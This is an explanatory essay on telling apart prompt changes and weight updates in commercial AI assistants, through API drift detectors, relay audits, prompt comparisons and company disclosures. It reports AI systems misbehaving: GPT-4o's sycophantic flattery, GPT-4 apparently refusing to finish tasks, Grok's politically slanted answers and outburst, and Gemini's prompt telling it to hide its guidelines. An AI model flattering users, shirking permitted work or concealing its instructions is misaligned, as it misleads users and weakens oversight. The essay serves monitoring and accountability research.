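The team looked for suitable inputs on 131 commercial endpoints, covering 78 models from 34 providers. They found at least one for 73% of the endpoints after trying 1,000 inputs, and for up to 78% with more inputs and special handling of models that reason before answering. They excluded endpoints with an average price above $0.50 per million tokens, so the results are weak evidence about the expensive models behind the best-known assistants. The search also failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because the method requires access to the first token the model writes.

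To test the method over time, the team checked an earlier set of 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. At those endpoints' prices, hourly checks would cost an average of $0.52 a year. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of the changes, a redirection of requests for one Mistral model to a larger one. This confirmation is valuable because it is independent of the test, but it concerns a complete replacement of the model, which is the easiest kind of change to detect.

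B3IT could still miss a serious fault that affects only some requests, such as Anthropic's misrouting of 2025. Chauvin and colleagues counted a change when the new answers differed from the reference by an average of at least 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, for at least four days. If 16% of answers come from a faulty server, as at the peak of the misrouting, the underlying difference can't exceed 0.16, even if the faulty server never gives a normal answer.

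### What an alarm leaves open

Other detectors compare longer texts. In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) had several models write fictional reviews, news stories and tweets, with 2,000 reviews from each OpenAI model. They scored the texts on features such as emotional tone and variety of vocabulary, then compared two models' scores with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. For instance, if 60% of the old model's reviews and 45% of the new model's score below a certain level of positivity, the gap at that level is 15 percentage points. With 2,000 reviews from each model, a largest gap of about 4.3 points would be significant at the usual 5% level.

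Simple features were enough to distinguish between models. Dima and colleagues also explored using the test to detect malicious text in a prompt that shifts the overall mood of the answers while each answer still looks normal. A flattering assistant could fit this description, since its extra compliments might stand out only across many answers. But if the test responds to both a new model and new text in the prompt, an outsider can't tell from an alarm which one caused it.

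Chauvin and colleagues consider this a reasonable limit for both of their methods. They want to detect any systematic change in output, including one caused by new graphics chips, and suggest taking an alarm as a reason to investigate further. A detector sensitive enough to respond to one step of fine-tuning will also respond to many changes that no user would notice, so an alarm on the day that flattery began is weak evidence that the detected change caused it.

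A test that finds no change can be more informative. If it is sensitive enough to register very small updates and finds nothing for a month, a large weight update to that endpoint in that time is unlikely. Public records of such tests on Opus 4.6 would have let outsiders check Anthropic's April 2026 statement that its API was unaffected.

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the related problem of relays, which resell access to other companies' models and may dishonestly substitute a cheaper one. The auditor repeatedly asks the relay and a trusted source to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. Models differ in how often they choose each option, so these frequencies serve as a fingerprint. In tests of all 240 possible substitutions among 16 models, five such questions and 250 requests were usually enough to detect a substitute.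 For the four models whose costs the team calculated, an audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents.

The audit sometimes raised an alarm when the relay served the right model with a changed configuration, and the rate of these alarms varied between models and settings. Miao and colleagues conclude that the test alone can't determine whether a discrepancy comes from another model, added tools or other changes to the service. The configuration changes they consider include a hidden system prompt.

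### Monitoring an API and a product together

Monitoring a company's consumer product as well as its API can narrow down the cause of a change. Suppose an outsider tests the API every day and also asks the product a fixed set of questions, in new conversations with memory switched off. If both use the same weights, seeing which tests detect a change can help distinguish a prompt change from a weight update.

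| API | Consumer product | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | Changes at the same time | New weights, or a fault in servers that both use |
| No change | Changes | The product's prompt, harness or settings |
| Changes | No change | The API's own servers or default instructions, or a change too small for the product test to detect |
| No change | No change | A change outside the tested questions, in users' own context, or only in what people are posting |

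Coincidences should be fairly rare. The 189 monitored endpoints changed an average of 0.86 times a year, so the chance that an unrelated API change falls on a particular day is about 0.24%. However, companies often release several changes together. If new weights and a new product prompt arrive on the same morning, both monitors will raise an alarm, and concluding that the weights changed will be correct but incomplete. Measuring how much each change contributed would still require a crossed comparison.

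The monitor on the consumer app has to use a weaker method than the one on the API. A consumer app doesn't return logprobs, and it usually doesn't let the user set the temperature, which B3IT requires. The outsider would have to compare ordinary text or repeated choices from a list, which takes many more requests. A small weight update to both the API and the app might therefore trigger an alarm only on the API.

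The whole scheme fails if the API and the product run different weights. Researchers building a sycophancy test around the time of ChatGPT's flattery episode used the GPT-4o API. Cheng, a co-author of the study, told VentureBeat's *After GPT-4o backlash, researchers benchmark models on moral endorsement* that this API served a version from late 2024, before OpenAI introduced and withdrew the overly sycophantic one. A monitor on that version would have detected no change during the episode, while a monitor on ChatGPT would have detected one. According to the table, the likely cause would then have been the prompt or the harness, which is the same mistake many users made when they read leaked prompts.

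API names that move to newer weights, such as "gpt-5.2-chat-latest", match a product better than names with a fixed date, though a company may still update the product first. The outsider should look for past occasions when both monitors changed together, because these support the assumption that the API and the product share weights. Months when neither changed don't support it.

For a similar reason, API monitoring would probably have missed Grok's incidents. Both papers by Chauvin and colleagues cite three changes to Grok's system prompt on X in 2025 as a reason to monitor models. These changes affected the bot on X, while the monitored endpoints were APIs. To detect the changes, outsiders would have needed to monitor the bot's public replies.

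An API may also have a prompt that the developer didn't write. In a forum thread, *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*, a developer posted what appeared to be default instructions in the GPT-5.2 API. They covered formatting, length and tone, and included the phrase "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery", which OpenAI had also added to ChatGPT's prompt in April 2025. OpenAI hasn't confirmed the text, and a model can misquote its instructions. If the text is genuine, OpenAI could change how its API models respond by editing a few lines of the prompt, and a change that appeared in both the API and ChatGPT would be weaker evidence of new weights.

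### Checking whether a known prompt is in use

When a prompt is leaked or published, outsiders can test whether the API model answers like the product when given that prompt. They can put the same questions to both many times and compare the two sets of answers. Miao and colleagues' method for identifying a substitute model suggests how to do this. They record the answers of several candidate models, then look for the candidate that makes the suspect model's answers most probable. The candidates could also be one model under several prompts.

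Suppose, with invented figures, that a question gets a "yes" 30% of the time under last month's prompt and 50% under this month's. The product answers "yes" 46 times in 100. The ratio of the two probabilities of that result is:

(0.5 / 0.3)⁴⁶ × (0.5 / 0.7)⁵⁴ ≈ 200

The answers are therefore about 200 times as probable under this month's prompt. The tester should choose questions that are likely to get different answers under the two prompts. A request to pick a colour, for example, may get the same answers under both.

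The figure of 200 depends on the API and the product having the same weights. If they don't, the rates of 30% and 50% may both be wrong for the product. A close match between their answers to many varied questions would suggest that both the prompt and the weights are right, since two errors would have to cancel out to produce it. A mismatch wouldn't show which was wrong. It could also come from text that the harness adds, so a genuine leaked prompt can still fail the test.

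### The "winter break" test of December 2023

Outsiders have more control when they stay within the API and change only the prompt. In late 2023, users complained that GPT-4 had become lazy, shortening its answers or telling them to do the work themselves. CIO Dive reported that OpenAI said it hadn't updated the model since 11 November and that the change wasn't intentional. Some users then suggested that the model had learned from human writing that people do less work in December. This would require ChatGPT to know the date, and a date in the system prompt changes even if nobody edits the rest of the prompt.

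Rob Lynch, a head of product at a legal data company, tested this idea with GPT-4 Turbo. In the post that Willison (2023) quoted, Lynch describes sending the same coding task through the API under two system prompts, one dated May and the other December. He collected 477 answers under each prompt. Their average length was 4,298 for May and 4,086 for December, a drop of 5%. He reported a p-value below 0.00000023 from a t-test, a standard comparison of two averages.

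The design was sound, since the model and task stayed the same and only the date differed. Ian Arawjo, a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard, objected to the statistics. *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?* (van der Watt, 2023) reports that he pointed out that answer lengths aren't normally distributed and found no significant difference with a more suitable test. CIO Dive also reported that some users had trouble reproducing Lynch's result.

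Arawjo's objection is weaker than it looks. A t-test compares averages, and averages of 477 answers are usually close to normally distributed even if the individual lengths aren't, unless a few extremely long answers dominate. A permutation test on Lynch's data would have settled this part of the dispute, since it doesn't assume normality.

Difficulty reproducing the result is a more serious problem, but a failed attempt is informative only if it used a large enough sample. Lynch's figures imply that the lengths had a standard deviation of roughly 630, so a tester would need about 140 answers per prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 212. With 50 per prompt, most attempts would miss the effect even if it were real.

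Matei Zaharia, a computer scientist who had studied changes in GPT-4, told CIO Dive that the difference was small and could be due to chance. If the p-value is right, chance alone is a poor explanation, and a hidden difference between the two batches is more plausible. For example, if Lynch collected all the May answers before the December ones, a server change in between could have affected the lengths. Alternating between the prompts would have prevented this. The test also used a single task, so even a real effect might not apply to other requests.

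Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* described the winter-break hypothesis as unproven, which is still fair. Even a confirmed 5% drop in answer length would have explained little of what users were complaining about, because a drop that small is hard to notice and users reported that the model was refusing to finish tasks. OpenAI's date of 11 November for the update doesn't rule out a weight change as the cause either, because people may have taken several weeks to notice its effects.

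*Syco-bench* applies the same kind of design to sycophancy. It runs each model with and without the system prompt from its maker's web product, so the difference between the two runs estimates how that prompt changes the behavior of the tested weights. Its four parts measure whether a model sides with the user against a friend, adopts the user's opinions, prefers ideas attributed to the user, and plays along with delusions. Models' scores on the four parts are only weakly related. A prompt edit could therefore make an assistant less likely to agree with users' opinions but no more likely to question a delusion, and a tester who measured only one of these could misjudge the edit.

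### Grok's answers under successive prompts

The most ambitious outside comparison of prompts is a 2025 New York Times investigation of Grok, *How Elon Musk Is Remaking Grok in His Image*, which examined thousands of answers, according to WBUR (2025). xAI had begun publishing Grok's prompts after the "white genocide" incident, so reporters could run versions from different dates through Grok's API. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that they used 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago.

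Some of Grok's answers changed sharply between the two prompts. With the 16 May prompt, it declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. With the 6 July prompt, which encouraged politically incorrect claims, it answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents. If the reporters ran both prompts on the same weights and repeated the question often enough to rule out random variation, the prompt caused the difference.

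The overall shift was less uniform. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) quotes the Times finding that, by 11 July, more than half of the answers had moved right, mainly those on government and the economy. About a third had moved left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination.

The count alone is weak evidence of a general move to the right. For example, 21 answers moving right and 14 moving left would fit the description, but if both directions were equally likely, at least 21 of the 35 would move right about 16% of the time. The division by subject is more interesting, because it suggests that the prompts had different effects on different topics. The strength of that evidence depends on how many times the reporters asked each question. If 4,000 answers were spread evenly over 41 questions and six versions of Grok, there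 would be only about 16 answers for each combination.

The Times also tested the version of Grok that xAI sells to businesses, without any of these prompts. The Decoder reports that its answers were much more neutral and similar to those of ChatGPT or Gemini. This is good evidence that the slant came largely from the prompts. The Decoder also attributes the slant to deliberate editorial choices. The wording of the prompts supports that for the answers that moved right, but xAI had no obvious reason to want the answers on abortion to move left. A test of outputs measures a prompt's effect, which can differ from what its writer intended.

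In its first update after Grok's "MechaHitler" outburst, xAI removed the public line about politically incorrect claims. According to heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"*, that update moved Grok's answers significantly to the left, and a later update reversed this within days. The line therefore probably affected Grok's ordinary political answers, even though xAI blamed the outburst on other instructions.

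The Times's method couldn't have reproduced the outburst, because the published prompts didn't contain the retired instructions that xAI blamed, and the survey questions sent to the API didn't include the hostile thread that Grok was answering on X. The method is much better suited to studying the slower political drift, which appeared in answers to plain questions.

It also measures the prompts' effects only on the weights the reporters used. xAI launched Grok 4 midway through the period they studied. If they ran every prompt on one model, the results show how the May and July prompts would have changed that model's answers, and exclude any change that came from the new weights. WBUR reports that Grok's answer to a question about the greatest threat to Western civilisation changed from misinformation to low fertility rates after Musk promised to "fix that by morning". To measure how much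 of such a change on X came from the prompt, the reporters would have needed to run the old and new prompts on the weights the bot was using at the time. If xAI's API still offered both the older Grok and Grok 4, they could have run every prompt on both models.

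## What companies disclose about prompts and model versions

The New York Times could test Grok's old prompts because xAI had published them. ChatGPT's users had no such record in April 2025. A dated history of the prompt would have let anyone check whether the "vibe" line was there before 24 April.

Companies also publish release notes, offer fixed model versions through their APIs and announce when they will retire a model. Some publish a model spec, a document describing how they want their models to behave. Each kind of disclosure helps answer a different question about an incident.

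| Disclosure | Question it can answer |
|---|---|
| Prompt history with dates | Was a phrase in the prompt before the behaviour began? |
| Release note that names the layer | Did the company change the prompt, the weights or a setting? |
| Fixed model version in the API | Do the old weights behave differently under the same prompt? |
| Retirement notice | When did a product switch to other weights, and how long can outsiders still test the old ones? |
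| Model spec with dates | Did the company want the new behaviour? |

### Whose prompts are public

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared companies' prompt disclosures. Chan found much the same in *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a March 2026 policy brief from the research organisation GovAI.

| Company | Prompts it publishes | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
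| Anthropic | A core prompt for each recent Claude model in its own apps, with dates | Versions used with web search; descriptions of tools |
| xAI | Templates for Grok's apps, its bot on X and its API, in a public repository | Text that other software adds |
| OpenAI | The Codex CLI prompt, in the tool's source code | ChatGPT's prompt |
| Google | None for Gemini | The whole prompt |

Anthropic began publishing its system prompts in August 2024. When xAI followed in May 2025, Neowin (2025) mistakenly called it the first frontier company to do so. The entries Anthropic adds between model launches are the most useful for attribution, because a new model often arrives with a new prompt. The Future of Life Institute counted three updates each for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. If Claude's manner had changed on the day of such an update, the prompt would have been the most obvious explanation. Comparing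 the app with the API would have helped test it, because Anthropic doesn't apply these updates to the API.

xAI publishes templates with conditions in them. In the Grok 3 prompt quoted in AI Futures Project's *Make The Prompt Public*, a post by a forecasting group, the lines about memory appear only if memory is on. A template therefore covers more situations than one user's leaked copy, though it doesn't show which lines applied to a particular answer. xAI's repository also includes the text it inserts into API requests. This is valuable to testers because Grok 4's chat and API prompts differ. Chan points out that only the chat version asks for a non-partisan viewpoint on certain political questions.

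It's unclear how current xAI's repository is. *grok-prompts*, an undated page on the code-tracking site SourcePulse, listed the last edit as six months old. In April 2026 Willison called Anthropic the only major lab publishing the prompts of its chat products, so he either overlooked xAI or considered its effort lapsed. Both are weak evidence that the repository is out of date, since xAI may not have changed the prompts. Willison also found the prompt of Grok Build, xAI's coding agent, in its released source code, but xAI had uploaded the code all at once, without earlier versions.

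In 2024, Google's Gemini image generator added black and brown people to pictures of Vikings and Nazi soldiers. AI Futures Project attributes this to a line in the prompt with instructions to include different genders and ethnicities and, at the end, not to reveal the guidelines.

### OpenAI's promise to announce subtle changes

OpenAI's release note for the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o more flattering described the model as "more proactive and better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes". Readers could tell from this that the model's manner had changed, but not that it might flatter them. On 2 May, OpenAI admitted that its notes had contained too little information. It promised to announce future updates to ChatGPT's models, "whether 'subtle' or not", and to explain their known limitations.

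The notes have since become more informative than in 2024, when an entry could be a single sentence. But they often leave out which layer OpenAI changed. These are seven updates to existing models from the following year:

| Date | Announced change | Layer named |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May 2025 | GPT-4o uses the image tool when it should | System prompt |
| 15 August 2025 | GPT-5 becomes warmer | None |
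| 3 October 2025 | GPT-5 Instant responds better to distress | Weights, by a reference to training |
| 22 January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant becomes more conversational | System prompt |
| 10 February 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant becomes more measured | None |
| 16 March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant uses fewer teasers such as "You'll never believe…" | None |
| 28 May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant becomes more natural, with fewer bullet points | None |

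The May 2026 update, like the one in February, reached the API, which suggests new weights. A brief, explicit statement from OpenAI would have been better evidence.

OpenAI has also announced some changes late. In June 2025 it withdrew a version of o4-mini after an increase in flagged content, and its *Model Release Notes* have an entry for the withdrawal but none for the deployment. An entry dated 4 February 2026 records a deliberate cut in thinking time made on 10 January. OpenAI listed known limitations for a voice update in June 2025, but none for the four 2026 style updates in the table. Outsiders can't count the changes OpenAI never announced, so they can't tell from the notes how fully it has kept its promise.

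Readers also have to check several logs. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* include the August 2025 change in tone, but the *Model Release Notes* don't. OpenAI's developer *Changelog* separately records updates to "chat-latest", the API name for the model currently used in ChatGPT.

It also helps when a company discloses that it plans to move a behaviour from the prompt into the weights. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT's study mode in July 2025, it said the mode ran on custom system instructions and that it planned to train the behaviour into its main models later. Anyone who later notices ChatGPT tutoring without study mode will therefore have a documented reason to suspect a weight update.

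Even complete release notes can leave several possible causes for a change in an assistant's personality. On 7 November 2025, OpenAI began applying users' personality settings to their existing chats as well as new ones. Five days later, it launched GPT-5.1, which it described as more conversational, and revised the personality presets. A user whose ChatGPT sounded different that week could have been noticing any of these changes.

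Anthropic's *Release notes* for its apps also give little detail about a model's manner. The 28 May 2026 entry for Claude Opus 4.8 lists improvements in coding, agentic skills, reasoning and practical knowledge work, and refers readers to a blog post for more. The entry shows when the new weights arrived but doesn't describe how the model's tone might differ.

### The warmer GPT-5 of August 2025

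OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and users complained that it was too reserved. On 15 August the company announced that it was making the model "warmer and friendlier", with small touches such as "Good question" or "Great start". It reported no rise in sycophancy in its internal tests. OpenAI did not specify in the announcement or the release note whether it had edited the prompt or trained new weights.

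Many developers had built products on GPT-5 through the API and needed to know whether the change affected them. In *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one of them asked whether it applied only to ChatGPT. Another user replied that "gpt-5-chat-latest" was synchronised with ChatGPT. But the first developer was using the basic GPT-5 model, and reported that "Great question!" had started appearing in its answers too. Someone else had seen no such change with a short prompt of their own, and nobody in the thread answered for OpenAI.

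If "Great question!" really had become more common in the basic model, the cause could have been new weights or an edit to hidden default instructions, like those a developer later reported for GPT-5.2. GPT-5 apparently had such instructions too. In *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, Willison (2025) describes asking the API for the current date on the day of the announcement and getting the right answer, even when his own system prompt told the model to speak French. One developer's impression of a change is weak evidence for either explanation.

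Some press coverage favoured the prompt as the cause. BGR's *AI Personality Changes* explained that a hidden system prompt dictates how chatbots behave. OpenAI had not said that the prompt was responsible for this update's behaviour, though a prompt edit was possible.

The best evidence suggests that the warmer tone OpenAI announced on 15 August came from new weights. That evidence appeared ten weeks later in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which compares how the model handled sensitive conversations before and after the October update. The addendum labels the earlier version "gpt-5-aug-15" and the later one "gpt-5-oct-3", and mentions tests that weren't available "when the August 15 model launched". OpenAI had described the October update as training, so if the two labels follow the same convention, it also deployed newly trained weights on 15 August.

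New weights therefore probably caused most of the change, but the addendum doesn't mention warmth, and OpenAI could have edited the prompt on the same day. The company doesn't appear to have said publicly whether it changed the weights, the prompt or both.

### Old versions and their retirement

The addendum also shows why it is useful to keep old model versions. OpenAI had written new tests for conversations in which a user shows signs of delusion or mania, and it could run them on the August model because it had saved a copy. On a scale where 1 is best, the August model scored 0.273 and the October model scored 0.926. OpenAI deliberately chose hard cases for the tests, so these scores don't describe ordinary conversations.

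Outsiders can do the same only with versions that a company keeps available under a fixed name. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o in March 2025, it first released the new weights in the API as "chatgpt-4o-latest", a name whose underlying model changes over time, and promised a dated version within weeks. OpenAI did not mention a dated version in its note on the flattering April update.

A moving name can also refer to a model that only some users get. OpenAI updated "chat-latest" on 7 October 2026, the day it began introducing GPT-6 in ChatGPT's chat tab. The name points to the model for Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise users, which was GPT-6 Sol. Users on the Free and Go plans were to get GPT-6 Luna, so a tester who compared "chat-latest" with a free ChatGPT account would have been comparing different weights.

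Retirement notices show how long testers have to collect a model's answers before it is withdrawn. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February but stay in the API, which gave ChatGPT users 15 days. OpenAI gave 30 days' notice for GPT-4.5 and 90 for o3. Anthropic gave about 30 days' notice in its May 2026 developer notes, *Claude Platform*, that a fast mode for Opus 4.6 would end.

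A model's retirement can also explain a change in the middle of a conversation. When OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, existing chats continued automatically on GPT-5.3 or GPT-5.4. A user who reopened an old chat might have found the assistant behaving oddly, but could tell from the retirement notice that the weights had changed, without running any tests.

### Objections to publishing prompts

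A company may fear that publishing its prompt will help competitors copy its product or help attackers get around its rules. Secrecy offers limited protection, because users extract and share many prompts anyway. xAI even released its prompts under a licence that lets others reuse them. Before xAI's difficulties in July 2025, its co-founder Igor Babuschkin wrote that the company deliberately left its prompts unprotected because users should be able to see what it asked Grok to do. Willison quotes the post, which was later deleted.

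Some text is risky to publish. AI Futures Project gives the example of a spec that lists little-known bomb-making techniques so that the model can avoid them. It suggests that companies black out such passages, explain why, and have outside experts confirm that nothing else is hidden there. A company that refuses to publish any of its prompt's wording could still publish the date of every edit. Outsiders would then know whether the prompt had changed in the week of an incident, and competitors would learn almost nothing.

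A more serious objection is that a prompt reveals nothing about training. AI Futures Project accepts that a company patiently planning to manipulate opinion could train the bias into the weights and so get around prompt transparency. It therefore wants companies to publish their specs as well. OpenAI already does, and its notes list dated revisions up to August 2026. A spec can show that a behaviour was unwanted, as with the flattery of April 2025, but the company can still fail to train the model to follow it. Even when the fault lies in the weights, a published prompt lets people rule out a suspicious phrase as the cause.

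The published text may also be incomplete or out of date. AI Futures Project acknowledged that the South Africa instruction of May 2025 might have entered Grok's input through a separate tool. In July, the lines that xAI blamed did come from other code. In response, Willison urged xAI, which had been updating its repository by hand, to make it update automatically whenever the company deployed a new prompt. Automatic updates would fix the delay, but they would reveal appended lines only if xAI published the full input the model receives, including text added by other software, with users' private data removed.

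Companies could also lie. AI Futures Project argues that regulators, investors and customers punish an explicit lie more harshly than silence, and that whistleblower protection would make lying even riskier. This argument is reasonable for deliberate fraud but less reassuring for mistakes. By xAI's account, it served the retired instructions unintentionally in July 2025, so a whistleblower would have had no lie to report.

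Changes in an assistant's manner are hard to describe in release notes. In August 2024 OpenAI wrote that it would like to tell users exactly how a new GPT-4o differed, but that measuring and communicating such differences was still a research problem. Even if a company can only describe the new behaviour vaguely, it should still disclose whether it changed the prompt or the weights, since it knows that without doing any research.

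### What the European code requires

Companies that sign the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to giving the EU's AI Office a Model Report on each model that could pose systemic risks (broadly, the most powerful models). Under Measure 7.1, the report must describe how the company intends the model to behave and include "the system prompt".

The code doesn't specify which prompt it means, although one model may run with several. Chan, a researcher offering an unofficial interpretation, argues that the report should give the prompts for all the company's own products that use the model, including its website, mobile apps and API, because otherwise the AI Office couldn't judge whether the company's safeguards were adequate.

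The requirement is narrower than an outsider investigating a personality change would want. Companies send the report to the AI Office, and Measure 7.1 doesn't require them to tell users about prompt edits. Chan reads the measure as intended to control systemic risks. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says the code's risk process applies before a company releases a new model or significantly updates an existing one. A small change in warmth might not count as a significant update.

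The code is also voluntary. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies may show in other ways that they comply with the law behind the code, the EU's AI Act. The Act's rules for these models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until a year later.

Chan also considers how the AI Office could check that a submitted prompt is the one in use. It could ask the company whether the text is current, request records of how the company prevents unauthorised edits, and compare the text with prompts that users have extracted. For the comparison, Chan links to Pliny's collection, the kind of leaked text that misled people about ChatGPT in April 2025. Leaks are better suited to this check because the AI Office would use them to find out what the prompt contained rather than what it caused.
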